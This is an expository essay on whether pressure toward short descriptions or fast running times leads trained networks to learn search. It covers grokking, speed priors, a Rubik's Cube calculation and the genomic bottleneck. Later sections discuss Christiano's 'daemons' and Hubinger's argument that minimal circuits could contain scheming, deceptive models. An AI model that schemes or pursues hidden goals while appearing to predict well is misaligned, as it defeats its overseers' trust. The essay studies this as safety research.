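In one of several tests of this theory, Varma and colleagues trained networks on sums with random answers, which the networks had to memorize. To reach the same confidence, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that used the rule did not. The required weight size varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some networks that used the rule.

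They then took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and this threshold didn't depend on the weight decay. They called this *ungrokking*. Under the theory, networks could also get stuck between memorizing and using the rule when the dataset was close to the critical size. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83 percent.

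Ungrokking matters for the compression argument because these networks had already learned the rule, and training removed it once memorizing was more efficient. This kind of pressure favors whichever method is more efficient for the training data.

The theory also doesn't depend on how either method works. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation where fixed tables of answers stood in for both circuits, one table correct on the test examples and the other wrong. The correct table took over because they had set it to need less weight, and it did so late because they had set it to be learned more slowly. A search would take over for the same reasons if it needed the least weight of any method, but the theory is no reason to think that it would.

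### Whether the cheaper method is also shorter

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain why small weights don't guarantee a short description. They treat a weight as a number with a maximum size and a smallest meaningful step. A weight between 0 and 1 with steps of 1/256 can hold eight bits. Halving its range removes only one bit, because the steps are still just as fine.

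They therefore measured description length more directly. They simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result into a file. The file grew while the network memorized and shrank when it learned the rule. Networks without regularization stayed complex and never learned the rule. On these tasks, training with suitable regularization replaced a longer description with a shorter one.

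### What later work has revised

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledged that this made their explanation incomplete. They guessed that gradient descent has some other bias that also favors the rule.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason weight decay so often seems necessary. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss further just by scaling up its outputs, which raises its confidence without changing any answer. Eventually the outputs become so large that rounding errors reduce the loss to exactly zero, and the network stops learning. When the researchers replaced the function that turns outputs into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, networks learned the rule without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. When they instead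 removed the part of each update that only scales up the outputs, the delay between memorizing the answers and learning the rule disappeared. The unregularized networks in DeMoss's experiments may therefore have failed more because of rounding errors than because they lacked a preference for short solutions.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also describes networks that learned the rule without weight decay while their weights grew, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency theory. The result shows that total weight need not fall, but a rule could still give more confidence per unit of weight than memorization while the total rises. However, the theory doesn't explain why training would favor efficient circuits when nothing penalizes weight.

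It is also unclear whether smaller weights help a network find the rule or finding the rule lets the weights shrink, as *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out. That paper attributes grokking to the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of a network's weights fixed throughout training. The network learned the rule at every size they tried, but making the weights 10 percent larger overall roughly doubled the time it took. The effect changed in networks that rescale their internal signals, as most transformers do.

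### Recalling tasks or learning a general method

The same choice arises in *in-context learning*, where a network learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied it with three kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest, each of several urns has its own mixture of colored balls. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and has to predict the next color.

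One way to predict the next draw is to memorize the urns used in training and average their color proportions, giving more weight to urns that better fit the draws so far. The other method works for any urn and only requires counting the draws of each color and adding one to each count. If 5 of 20 draws were red and there are eight colors, it gives red a probability of 6/28, or 21 percent. The first method predicts better on the training urns, but its description gets longer with every urn it memorizes.

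The networks behaved as if they had memorized the urns when there were few, and as if they were counting when there were many. With intermediate numbers of urns, they started with counting, the more general method, and shifted toward recall as training went on. Varma and colleagues cite a related finding by Singh and colleagues, whose networks gradually lost a general in-context method when trained without weight decay but kept it when trained with weight decay.

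Wurgaft and colleagues explain these shifts as a trade between accuracy and complexity. After *N* steps of training, the odds of recall against the general method are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{recall}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\bigr)$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the average training loss is with recall than with the other method. Each *K* is the compressed size of a program for one of the methods, including any urns it stores, and α, β and γ are fitted to the networks' behavior. Early in training, the second term dominates and favors the shorter method. The first term grows with further training on the same urns, so the networks eventually switch to recall, which is more accurate. Adding urns makes the recall program longer, which delays the switch.

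The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well with only three fitted numbers. On a task that required fitting lines to data, it explained 97 percent of the variation on average. The researchers report that its accuracy depends on assuming a bias toward simple methods. This is some of the best evidence that program length, measured in an ordinary programming language, can help predict what a network learns.

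The results give less support to the idea that larger networks prefer simpler solutions. Networks with wider layers memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased. This doesn't contradict Hubinger's claim about double descent, because that claim concerns solutions that fit the training data equally well, and here memorization fits better. But it means a shorter method can lose its advantage as networks grow.

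The formula also describes only the networks' outputs, and networks that behave like one method may contain several mechanisms. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers to resume labeled series of numbers after interruptions. The networks used the label to predict the first number after an interruption, but relied mostly on the preceding numbers to predict the second. Different circuits made these two predictions, and the networks learned to make the second much earlier in training.

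### Penalizing description length directly

If short descriptions matter, engineers could penalize length instead of weight size. Abudy and colleagues, whose 139-bit network survived under such a penalty, compared that penalty with standard ones on six artificial languages. Some languages required counting, such as strings of matched parentheses. Others required tracking nested structure, as in parentheses mixed with brackets, addition formulas, or sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

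For each language, Abudy and colleagues took a small recurrent network that solved it and put one copy into a population of random networks. An evolutionary procedure then changed connections and weights for up to 25,000 generations. The table shows the percentage by which the winning networks' scores on test strings were worse than the best possible score. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, as in weight decay.

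| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of *a* and *b* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Simple English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The negative score is possible because the test strings are only a sample of the language. The standard penalties did well on some of the counting languages but badly on parentheses with brackets and on simple English. When the procedure could change only the weights, the standard penalties did nearly as well as the length penalty on the two languages with equal numbers of letters, but L2 still missed the best score on simple English by 39 percent.

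The length penalty didn't always keep the exact rule either. For parentheses with brackets, the exact network took 579 bits to describe, and the selected network took 327. The training strings took about 9 more bits to encode with the selected network, so its total under the two-part code was about 243 bits shorter. It also predicted new strings slightly less well. If its errors continued at the same rate, the exact network would have the shorter total with about 29 times as much data. Pressure for short descriptions can therefore select an approximate rule over an exact one, much as it might select heuristics over an exact search.

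These experiments show which solution a penalty keeps, but not whether training can find it from scratch. When Shaw and colleagues trained networks from scratch with a length penalty designed for gradient descent, training failed to find the short solution. They found a possible reason in a simpler test, where a two-layer network only had to copy its input. The short solution needs weights grouped tightly around several values, but training pulled them toward a single broad group.

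### A map that is no shorter than a table

Networks can also replace a lookup table with a solution that isn't shorter. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorize a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The networks learned which points are neighbors and, for three-quarters of the paths, practiced naming the first step from the center toward the far end. On the remaining paths, their accuracy was as high as 100 percent, in graphs of up to 50,000 points.

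The network had arranged its internal representations like a map, with points on the same path close together. To choose the first step, it only needed to find which neighbor of the center lay closest to the target. If it had stored only a table of neighbors, it would have had to trace a path of up to ten links backward without writing out any intermediate steps. Such long chains of lookups are very hard for networks to learn when they are trained only on the final answer.

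Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject the natural explanation that the map is a compressed form of the table. The links in such a graph are arbitrary, so no short rule generates them. They calculate that a table takes either the same number of bits as the map or at most twice as many, and that the same holds for the size of the weights. The difference disappears when a network uses separate weights for reading and writing each point, but a less tidy map still forms.

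They also ruled out several other explanations. The map appeared even when the networks trained only on neighbors, not on finding paths. It also appeared without weight decay, in networks that could have stored the table instead. The map wasn't easier to find either, since on small graphs gradient descent could learn a table in two steps but took about a hundred to form a map.

Their partial answer is a *spectral bias*, a tendency to build representations from the broadest patterns in the graph, such as which regions lie far apart. They showed that in a simplified two-layer network, this bias arises without any pressure for compactness. Why deeper networks learn the map rather than the table is still an open question, and the researchers acknowledge that another measure of complexity might explain it. For now, the fact that a network replaces a table with something more general is not in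 itself evidence of pressure toward short descriptions.

### Whether any of these rules is a search

Grokking and the urn experiments show that training can select compact rules when there are enough distinct examples or tasks, and when regularization or a bias toward simplicity is strong enough. The networks in these experiments rotate angles, add logarithms, count, or keep track of open brackets, and none of these rules is a search.

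The addition network scores each of the 113 possible answers and returns the highest, but this can't be enough to count as search, because every classifier scores its possible outputs. The map example is a little closer to search, since the network in effect compares possible first steps by how near they are to a target. But it doesn't look ahead, because training has already stored the distances. In the urn experiments, recall compares candidates by weighing every stored urn against the draws, and the pressure for short descriptions favored the method that makes no such comparison.

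This is only weak evidence against learned search, because most of these tasks have short direct solutions. Path-finding is the exception. In an earlier version of that task, each input contained a new graph, so the network couldn't use a map stored in its weights and needed a method that worked on any graph. It could have traced the path back from its far end without comparing alternatives, but standard training failed to find this short procedure, even on very small graphs.

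## How charging for running time changes the comparison

A short search program can take far longer to run than a lookup table, and description length does not measure this difference. The compression argument therefore holds only if the extra running time of search does not outweigh its shorter description. That depends on how heavily one penalizes running time, and theorists have proposed several penalties that rank the same methods in different orders.

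### Measures that charge for time

*Levin's complexity*, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes to produce *x*. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so running a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits.

A *speed prior* is a weighting over programs that penalizes running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare it with a version of their own based on Kt. Leaving out constant factors, a program's weight is

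$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t}\ \text{(Schmidhuber)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t}\ \text{(Kt version)}$$

Halving a program's running time doubles its weight in both the Kt version and Schmidhuber's speed prior. Shortening the program by one bit doubles its weight in the Kt version but quadruples it in Schmidhuber's. Despite its name, the speed prior therefore penalizes length more heavily, relative to running time, than the Kt version does.

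Both versions penalize running time only mildly. Filan and colleagues prove that, over the first *n* symbols of a sequence, a predictor based on the Kt version makes a number of errors that grows only with log *n* if some program generates the sequence in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*). The running time of such a program adds only a multiple of log *n* bits to its score.

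A *linear charge* penalizes slow programs much more heavily. It adds a fixed number of bits λ for every step, so a program's total is |*p*| + λ*t*, and running a thousand times longer makes the λ*t* term a thousand times larger.

*Circuit size* measures description length and running time together. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates without loops, in which each gate computes a simple function of the inputs or of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates. Since every gate runs once per input, each one adds to both the description and the computation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a small circuit as a compressed table with a *local decoder*, which can return any one entry without unpacking the others. The decoder need not compare candidates, so a circuit can be far smaller than a table without being a search.

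### Rubik's Cube under each measure

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions. Suppose a policy has to find the first move of a shortest solution from any of them. A move here is a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn of one of the six faces, so there are 18 moves.

A full table needs log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, for each position. That comes to 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, or 22 million terabytes.

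Brute-force search tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until one solves the cube. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) gives the number of sequences at each length, excluding obvious duplicates such as two twists of the same face in a row. The number grows about 13-fold with each further move and reaches 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> at 18 moves. The program is short, and 4,000 bits seems a fair estimate of its length, since the small chess program is about that long.

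Korf combined search with stored estimates. One table gives the number of moves needed to solve the eight corner pieces alone, for each of their 88,179,840 arrangements. Two more tables each do the same for six of the edge pieces, which have 42,577,920 arrangements. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving any part of it, so the largest of the three numbers is a lower limit on the moves still needed. This is Wentworth's problem relaxation, with the results computed and stored in advance. If the program is looking for an 18-move solution, has made ten moves, and the tables show that at least nine more are needed, it can abandon that sequence.

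The three tables hold 173,335,680 numbers of four bits each, which makes 6.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits or 82 megabytes. On ten random cubes, which needed 16 to 18 moves, the program examined 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> positions on average. At the speed of Korf's computer, 700,000 positions per second, this takes about six days, while a brute-force search to 18 moves would take 11 million years.

The tables don't have to be part of the program. Korf's computer built them in about an hour, in which it could have examined some 2.5 billion positions. A program could therefore store only the instructions for building them and start from scratch with every cube. If those instructions take another 2,000 bits, the four methods compare as follows, with time counted in positions examined:

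| Method | Length (bits) | Time per cube | Kt | Length plus one bit per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Brute force | 4,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4,068 | 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Korf's search, tables stored | 6.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
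| Korf's search, tables rebuilt | 6,000 | 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 6,038 | 3.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

Brute force ranks first under Kt. Its running time of 11 million years adds 68 bits to its score. Korf's stored tables would reduce that by 29 bits but add 690 million bits to the program's length. A version that rebuilds the tables instead of storing them also ranks below brute force, unless its extra instructions fit into 29 bits. Schmidhuber's prior gives the same ranking by a wider margin. Counting each position as a thousand machine steps would add only ten bits to each search. The compression argument therefore still holds with a logarithmic penalty for time, but the method it favors is too slow for anyone to use.

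Under a linear charge, the full table and brute force cost the same when

$$\lambda = \frac{1.8\times10^{20} - 4{,}000}{2.5\times10^{20} - 1} \approx 0.73 \text{ bits per position}$$

The full table has a lower total than brute force only when the charge per position is above break-even. At the break-even charge, Korf's search with stored tables totals about 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, some 700 million times less than either. The full table has a lower total than Korf's search only when the charge exceeds 500 million bits per position, and brute force does only when the charge is below about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> bits. Between those two charges, which differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, a mixture of table and search has a lower total than either method alone.

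Measuring circuit size changes the comparison again, because a circuit can't reuse its gates. A direct translation of brute force needs at least one gate for every position it examines, and a full table needs gates to pick one entry out of 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Korf's search loses most of its advantage, since in the most straightforward circuit each of its 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> lookups needs its own gates to pick from 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> table entries, or about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> gates in total. A circuit that handled many lookups together could use far fewer gates, and nobody knows how small the best circuit for the cube is.

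Most people instead solve the cube by memorizing sequences of twists that put a few pieces in place without disturbing the ones already there. According to Korf, such solutions usually take 50 to 100 moves. These heuristics have short descriptions and run quickly, without comparing alternatives. They fail here only because the task demands a shortest solution. If the task penalized extra moves only slightly, they would beat all four methods in the table under any substantial linear charge for running time.

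### Trading memory for time

Korf's figures follow a simple rule. Let *n* be the number of positions, *m* the number of stored estimates and *b* the factor by which the sequences multiply with each move. A typical solution is about log<sub>*b*</sub> *n* moves long, and the stored estimates average about log<sub>*b*</sub> *m*. The search only has to cover the difference, so it examines about

$$t \approx b^{\,\log_b n - \log_b m} = \frac{n}{m}$$

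positions. Doubling the memory halves the time. Korf calls this analysis informal, and it relies partly on two errors that pull in opposite directions. For his tables it predicts 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> positions, and he measured 1.4 times as many. Grumser (2022) later built nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the rule still held at sizes a thousand times greater.

The rule explains why mixtures do so well under a linear charge. The total is 4*m* bits for the table plus λ*n*/*m* for the search. The product of these two terms doesn't depend on *m*, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. With a charge of one bit per position, the best table holds about 3.3 billion estimates, or 1.6 gigabytes, and leaves 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> positions to search. The total is then 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, compared with around 10<sup>20</sup> for a pure table or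 a pure search. The total for the best mixture grows with the square root of the number of positions, while the total for a pure table or a pure search grows in proportion to that number.

Under Kt, the same calculation gives no reason to store anything, because doubling the table reduces the logarithmic time term by only one bit, however large the table is.

Most tasks also have some situations that come up much more often than others. An entry of *b* bits is worth storing if

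$$b < \lambda\, q\, t$$

where *q* is the chance that a given task needs the entry and *t* is the number of steps it then saves. Suppose that a step costs a millionth of a bit and that working out an answer takes 10<sup>11</sup> steps. An answer needed in one task out of a thousand is then worth up to 100 bits, while an answer needed in one task out of a million is worth a tenth of a bit and should be worked out afresh.

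One participant in a discussion of speed priors applied this reasoning to chess endings. Selecting for both small size and speed would probably produce a program that stores a few megabytes of tables for the most common endings. It would use these tables to compute the rest faster when needed. The participant expected a system trained on many board games to learn this general design and adapt it to each game.

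It also matters whether building the tables counts toward a system's running time. Korf points out that one can spread the hour of preparation over every cube solved afterward. A system that keeps its memory between tasks can likewise build a table once and reuse it. Hubinger and colleagues expect such memory to favor mesa-optimizers, because a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. A network without lasting memory has to either rebuild its table for each input or store in its weights a table built during training.

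### Whether a charge for time removes search

The cube example is relevant to a prediction in the paper that set out the compression argument. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalties on description length favor mesa-optimizers and penalties on running time disfavor them. In their view, a mesa-optimizer does some of the work that the base optimizer would otherwise do. If running time is penalized, it is better for the base optimizer to find useful heuristics in advance. They add that engineers already use far more computation to train most networks than to run them, which also favors doing the work in training.

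For Rubik's Cube, penalizing running time shifts work from the search to the lookup tables, as predicted. Korf's program examines about 700 million times fewer positions than brute force, but it still examines hundreds of billions of them, scores them against a goal and returns the best solution. A moderate time penalty therefore makes search smaller and better informed without eliminating it.

In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what happens when the only penalty is on computation. He was worried about "daemons", roughly what Hubinger and colleagues later called mesa-optimizers. He defined a daemon as a system with its own goals that makes good predictions because doing so currently serves those goals. Christiano was fairly convinced that a search for the shortest program, with no limit on running time, would produce daemons. He asked whether the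 smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be one, and suspected that it couldn't.

He reasoned that a daemon does unnecessary work because it has to decide whether to predict well before it does so. A circuit that predicts without making this decision would be smaller. This is hard to prove because the parts of a circuit can be tangled together. In the extreme case, somebody could scramble a daemon's circuit with cryptography, and no efficient procedure could then extract the smaller circuit, even though it exists.

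One commenter proposed a counterexample. Suppose a circuit must predict what a person will say after thinking for *n* steps, where *n* can be anything up to some maximum. The obvious circuit chains together copies of a one-step simulator, then uses gates to select the *n*th result. Removing those gates and always returning the final result makes the circuit smaller. Its predictions are still correct if, on every input that could occur in training, the simulated person has resolved not to change their answer after step *n*. The smallest circuit might therefore depend on the cooperation of the person it simulates.

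Christiano's intuition is about reasoning about motives, but a circuit could search without doing that. The smallest circuit for optimal cube solutions doesn't need to reason about whether it wants to solve the cube, but it may well have to compare moves. Hubinger and colleagues went further, conjecturing that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they called this speculative.

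Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, then argued against relying on a charge for running time to prevent scheming models. Some tasks come with their own training data, such as "classify this image according to these labeled examples". The fastest way to solve all tasks of this form may be to run a learning process that finds a good model for the examples, and then apply that model. The fastest learning process need not find the fastest model, so it could find a slower one that schemes.

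In the formal part of the argument, Hubinger joins all the tasks into one environment, which starts in one of them at random and never moves to another. Doing well in this environment is the same as doing well on the whole set of tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. If the learning process inside that circuit finds a deceptive model on even one task, then there is a single environment whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

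A commenter noticed that the proof never uses any property of deception or the assumption that the circuit searches, so it would also work for any other behavior. Hubinger agreed, and replied that he had discussed search to make the assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the fastest solver of many tasks contains a learning process.

Rohin Shah doubted this premise. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't directly write a program that recognizes images. If they could, that program would be faster than one that first has to learn. Selecting for the fastest solution should therefore replace any search with its result, just as it should remove any scheming. Without a preference for short programs, a giant lookup table is also an alternative to a program that learns. Such a table can be very fast, and quite small if the environment is deterministic.

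Hubinger had already considered lookup tables in a footnote to the essay. He conceded that the smallest circuit would probably look like one at first, but argued that each further task adds entries, whereas a learning process takes a constant amount of time per task. Replying to Shah, he gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex function, roughly any bowl-shaped curve or surface. There are infinitely many such functions, and he said he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. Even for a large finite set, looking up the answer in a huge table could be slow.

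Shah granted that a lookup table is not the way to handle infinitely many inputs. He thought the fastest program would combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly, and that one uses learning when one doesn't know enough to write those heuristics down.

Hubinger's example can support either of them. If the convex function is quadratic, solving a set of linear equations gives the lowest point directly, with no candidates to compare. Convex functions in general have no such formula, and the known methods improve a guess step by step.

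Learning does not always involve search. The networks in the urn experiments could learn from new data just by counting. Even if Hubinger is right that fast solvers of many tasks must learn, some of them may learn by direct calculation rather than search.

### What it costs to read a table

A later analysis, written under Hubinger's mentorship, compares how the length and running time of the table and the learner grow with the number of tasks. The table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the time to look up an answer grows logarithmically. The analysis assumes that the learner's length grows only logarithmically and that its running time eventually grows about as fast as the table's. A measure that penalizes both length and running time would then favor the learner once there are enough tasks. The weak point of this conclusion, also noted in the analysis, is that a compressed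 table might be just as short as the learner. The logical rules for chess endings show how far a table can be compressed.

In the discussion, one participant objected that a hash table answers in constant time however many entries it has, so it's unclear how learning could ever be faster. The most useful reply distinguished programs from circuits. A program that can read selected parts of its memory may store a huge table and read only one row, in which case the table is always faster than learning. A circuit uses every gate for every input, so it has to process the whole table each time. Even in a program, a lookup takes some time, since it must at least read the question and write the answer.

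For the cube, the minimum time needed to read a question is tiny compared with searching, since a position takes 66 bits to specify and Korf's search covers 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> positions. Other models of the machine make the table much slower. In the formal setting that Filan and colleagues use, the machine reads its program from a tape that moves in only one direction. To reach an entry, it has to pass over all the earlier ones, on average about half of the table's 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, so the table takes nearly as long as brute force.

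Shah initially thought that the smallest circuit and the fastest program would be much the same thing, but withdrew this after Hubinger's reply. The dispute about which method is fastest was therefore partly about what counts as a step. A giant table is the fastest method when reading one row takes few steps, but not when the machine has to carry all the table's rows through every computation.

### What a neural network pays for time

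Plain feedforward networks resemble circuits because they use every weight once per input. But minimizing a circuit's size means removing every unneeded gate, whereas engineers fix a network's size before training starts, and there is no penalty for a weight that does nothing.

*Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* fits this situation better. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an output within a time limit *t* fixed in advance. Goldberg and colleagues write it as *K*<sup>*t*</sup>, which is easy to confuse with Levin's Kt. Among programs that finish in time, only length matters. Vendrov's fixed budget works the same way.

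With a hard limit, Korf's rule determines how much a cube solver has to store. A search that may examine *T* positions needs about *n*/*T* estimates:

| Positions allowed per cube | Estimates needed | Size at four bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 22 megabytes |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 22 gigabytes |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 22 terabytes |
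| 1 | 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 22 million terabytes |

The terabyte row and the last row go beyond the sizes that Grumser tested. A program could also build some of its tables instead of storing them, but only if the time limit allows it. As the limit tightens, the solver has to store more and search less, with no sharp point where it changes from a search into a table. One pass through a network can examine far fewer than a million cube positions, so a network that used Korf's method to find shortest solutions in one pass would need an impossibly large table. It would have to use a better method or produce longer solutions, as people do.

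The time limit also depends on the architecture. Christiano thought his question about circuits mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training has a strong built-in preference for simplicity, for example when a network uses the same weights in many places. A network that reuses weights, either in a loop or through written reasoning, can run a much longer search without storing any extra bits.

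Engineers can also charge for time directly, for example by subtracting a little from the reward for every token of reasoning, or by rewarding a network for answering at an early layer. Either would be a linear charge. The calculation for the cube suggests that a small charge of this kind would remove wasteful search and encourage the model to store frequent answers, and that only an extremely steep one would make it worthwhile to store nearly everything.

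### How much work a shallow circuit can hold

All of this assumes that the work done in advance goes into something like a table, whose size is easy to calculate. Weights might store the results of a long computation much more compactly. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses this possibility in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025). A family of circuits is *nonuniform* if no single short program has to generate the circuits for all input lengths. Each circuit can then contain the results of any amount of earlier computation, without that computation being counted. Fortnow had regarded this freedom mostly as a technicality. He changed his mind because of trained networks, whose weights store the results of a long training process that finishes before the network is used.

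Theorists roughly model neural networks as circuits of *threshold gates*. Each gate multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value. The number of layers is fixed, but the number of gates can grow polynomially with input length. A reader objected that newer networks keep adding layers. Fortnow admitted that the match between theory and practice is loose, but thought the recent trend was toward wider and shallower networks, though "shallow" can still mean hundreds of layers.

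Mathematicians have proved very little about what these circuits can't do. Fortnow notes that nobody can rule out the possibility that they can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. He would be very surprised if they could, but he writes that AI has shown such circuits to be "far more powerful than we would ever have expected".

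The rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 hasn't closed this gap. In October, Goldberg and colleagues still listed finding an explicit function that needs more than polynomially many gates in a two-layer threshold circuit as an open problem. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which shows that some polynomials need very large circuits built from addition and multiplication, but Fortnow explained that this doesn't give the corresponding result for Boolean circuits. In December, he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

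This ignorance limits what anybody can infer from the difficulty of a task. A network that plays well in positions where known programs must look far ahead may not look ahead itself, even if no table could hold the answers. We could conclude that it does if somebody had proved that every circuit of its size and depth that gives those answers must compare alternatives, but no such proof exists, even for two layers. A shallow network may hold a compressed form of the answers that nobody has thought of, and the only way to find out is to look inside it.

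## The genome as a limit on what evolution can specify

People can plan, and nobody designed them to, so natural selection has produced search at least once. It could specify much less information than gradient descent can, because whatever animals inherit biologically has to fit into a genome. If that limit is the reason people plan, the human brain is evidence that pressure for short descriptions leads to search.

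### How much a genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the size of the human genome with the size of a wiring list for the human brain. The genome has about three billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each one holds two bits, and the whole genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, which makes at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. It takes log₂ 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, to name the neuron at the far end of a connection, so the list takes

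$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a little under the six orders of magnitude that Zador gives. This gap is the *genomic bottleneck*. It doesn't depend much on the details. If each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbors, 14 bits would be enough to name one of them, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long.

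The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a grid with one bit for every pair of neurons would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, enough to store that grid two thousand times. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

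In larger brains, then, the genome has to encode rules for growing the wiring. These can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which can be stated in little more space than the rules of Go. Following this rule requires a search, but the search happens while the network is being built, and the resulting network may play without searching.

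Real brains seem to have compressible wiring. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) review studies of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They conclude that a few standard patterns of connection between cell types describe it efficiently, because the same patterns recur across regions and mammal species.

The genome's 750 megabytes are a short description of an organism only relative to the living cells that interpret them, and every description length depends on a decoder in this way. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that the genome is not a blueprint, because its parts don't correspond to parts of the body. They compare it to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In the genome's case, the growing embryo does the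 reconstruction, and it relies heavily on the physics and chemistry of its cells.

### Which table the genome rules out

Zador writes that the worm's genome can encode a "lookup table", meaning a list of connections rather than a policy that stores an action for every situation. The genomic bottleneck rules out such a list for large brains, but it constrains stored behavior much less, because an inherited reaction may take few bits to specify. For example, mice react defensively to a shape that looms overhead, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the further example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

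Suppose a reaction of this kind takes 1,000 bits. One percent of the human genome would then have room for 60,000 such reactions, or for 15,000 copies of a 4,000-bit search program. The genome is far too short to list connections but can still hold many heuristics, so its length doesn't force a choice between heuristics and search.

Zador concludes that most animal behavior is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger case. Experimenters blocked all activity in the neurons of developing fish, so the fish could not learn. Once the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond properly to what they saw.

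Innate behavior has the advantage of working immediately. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults perform equally well, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only if it leads to better adult performance.

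### Networks grown from a small genome

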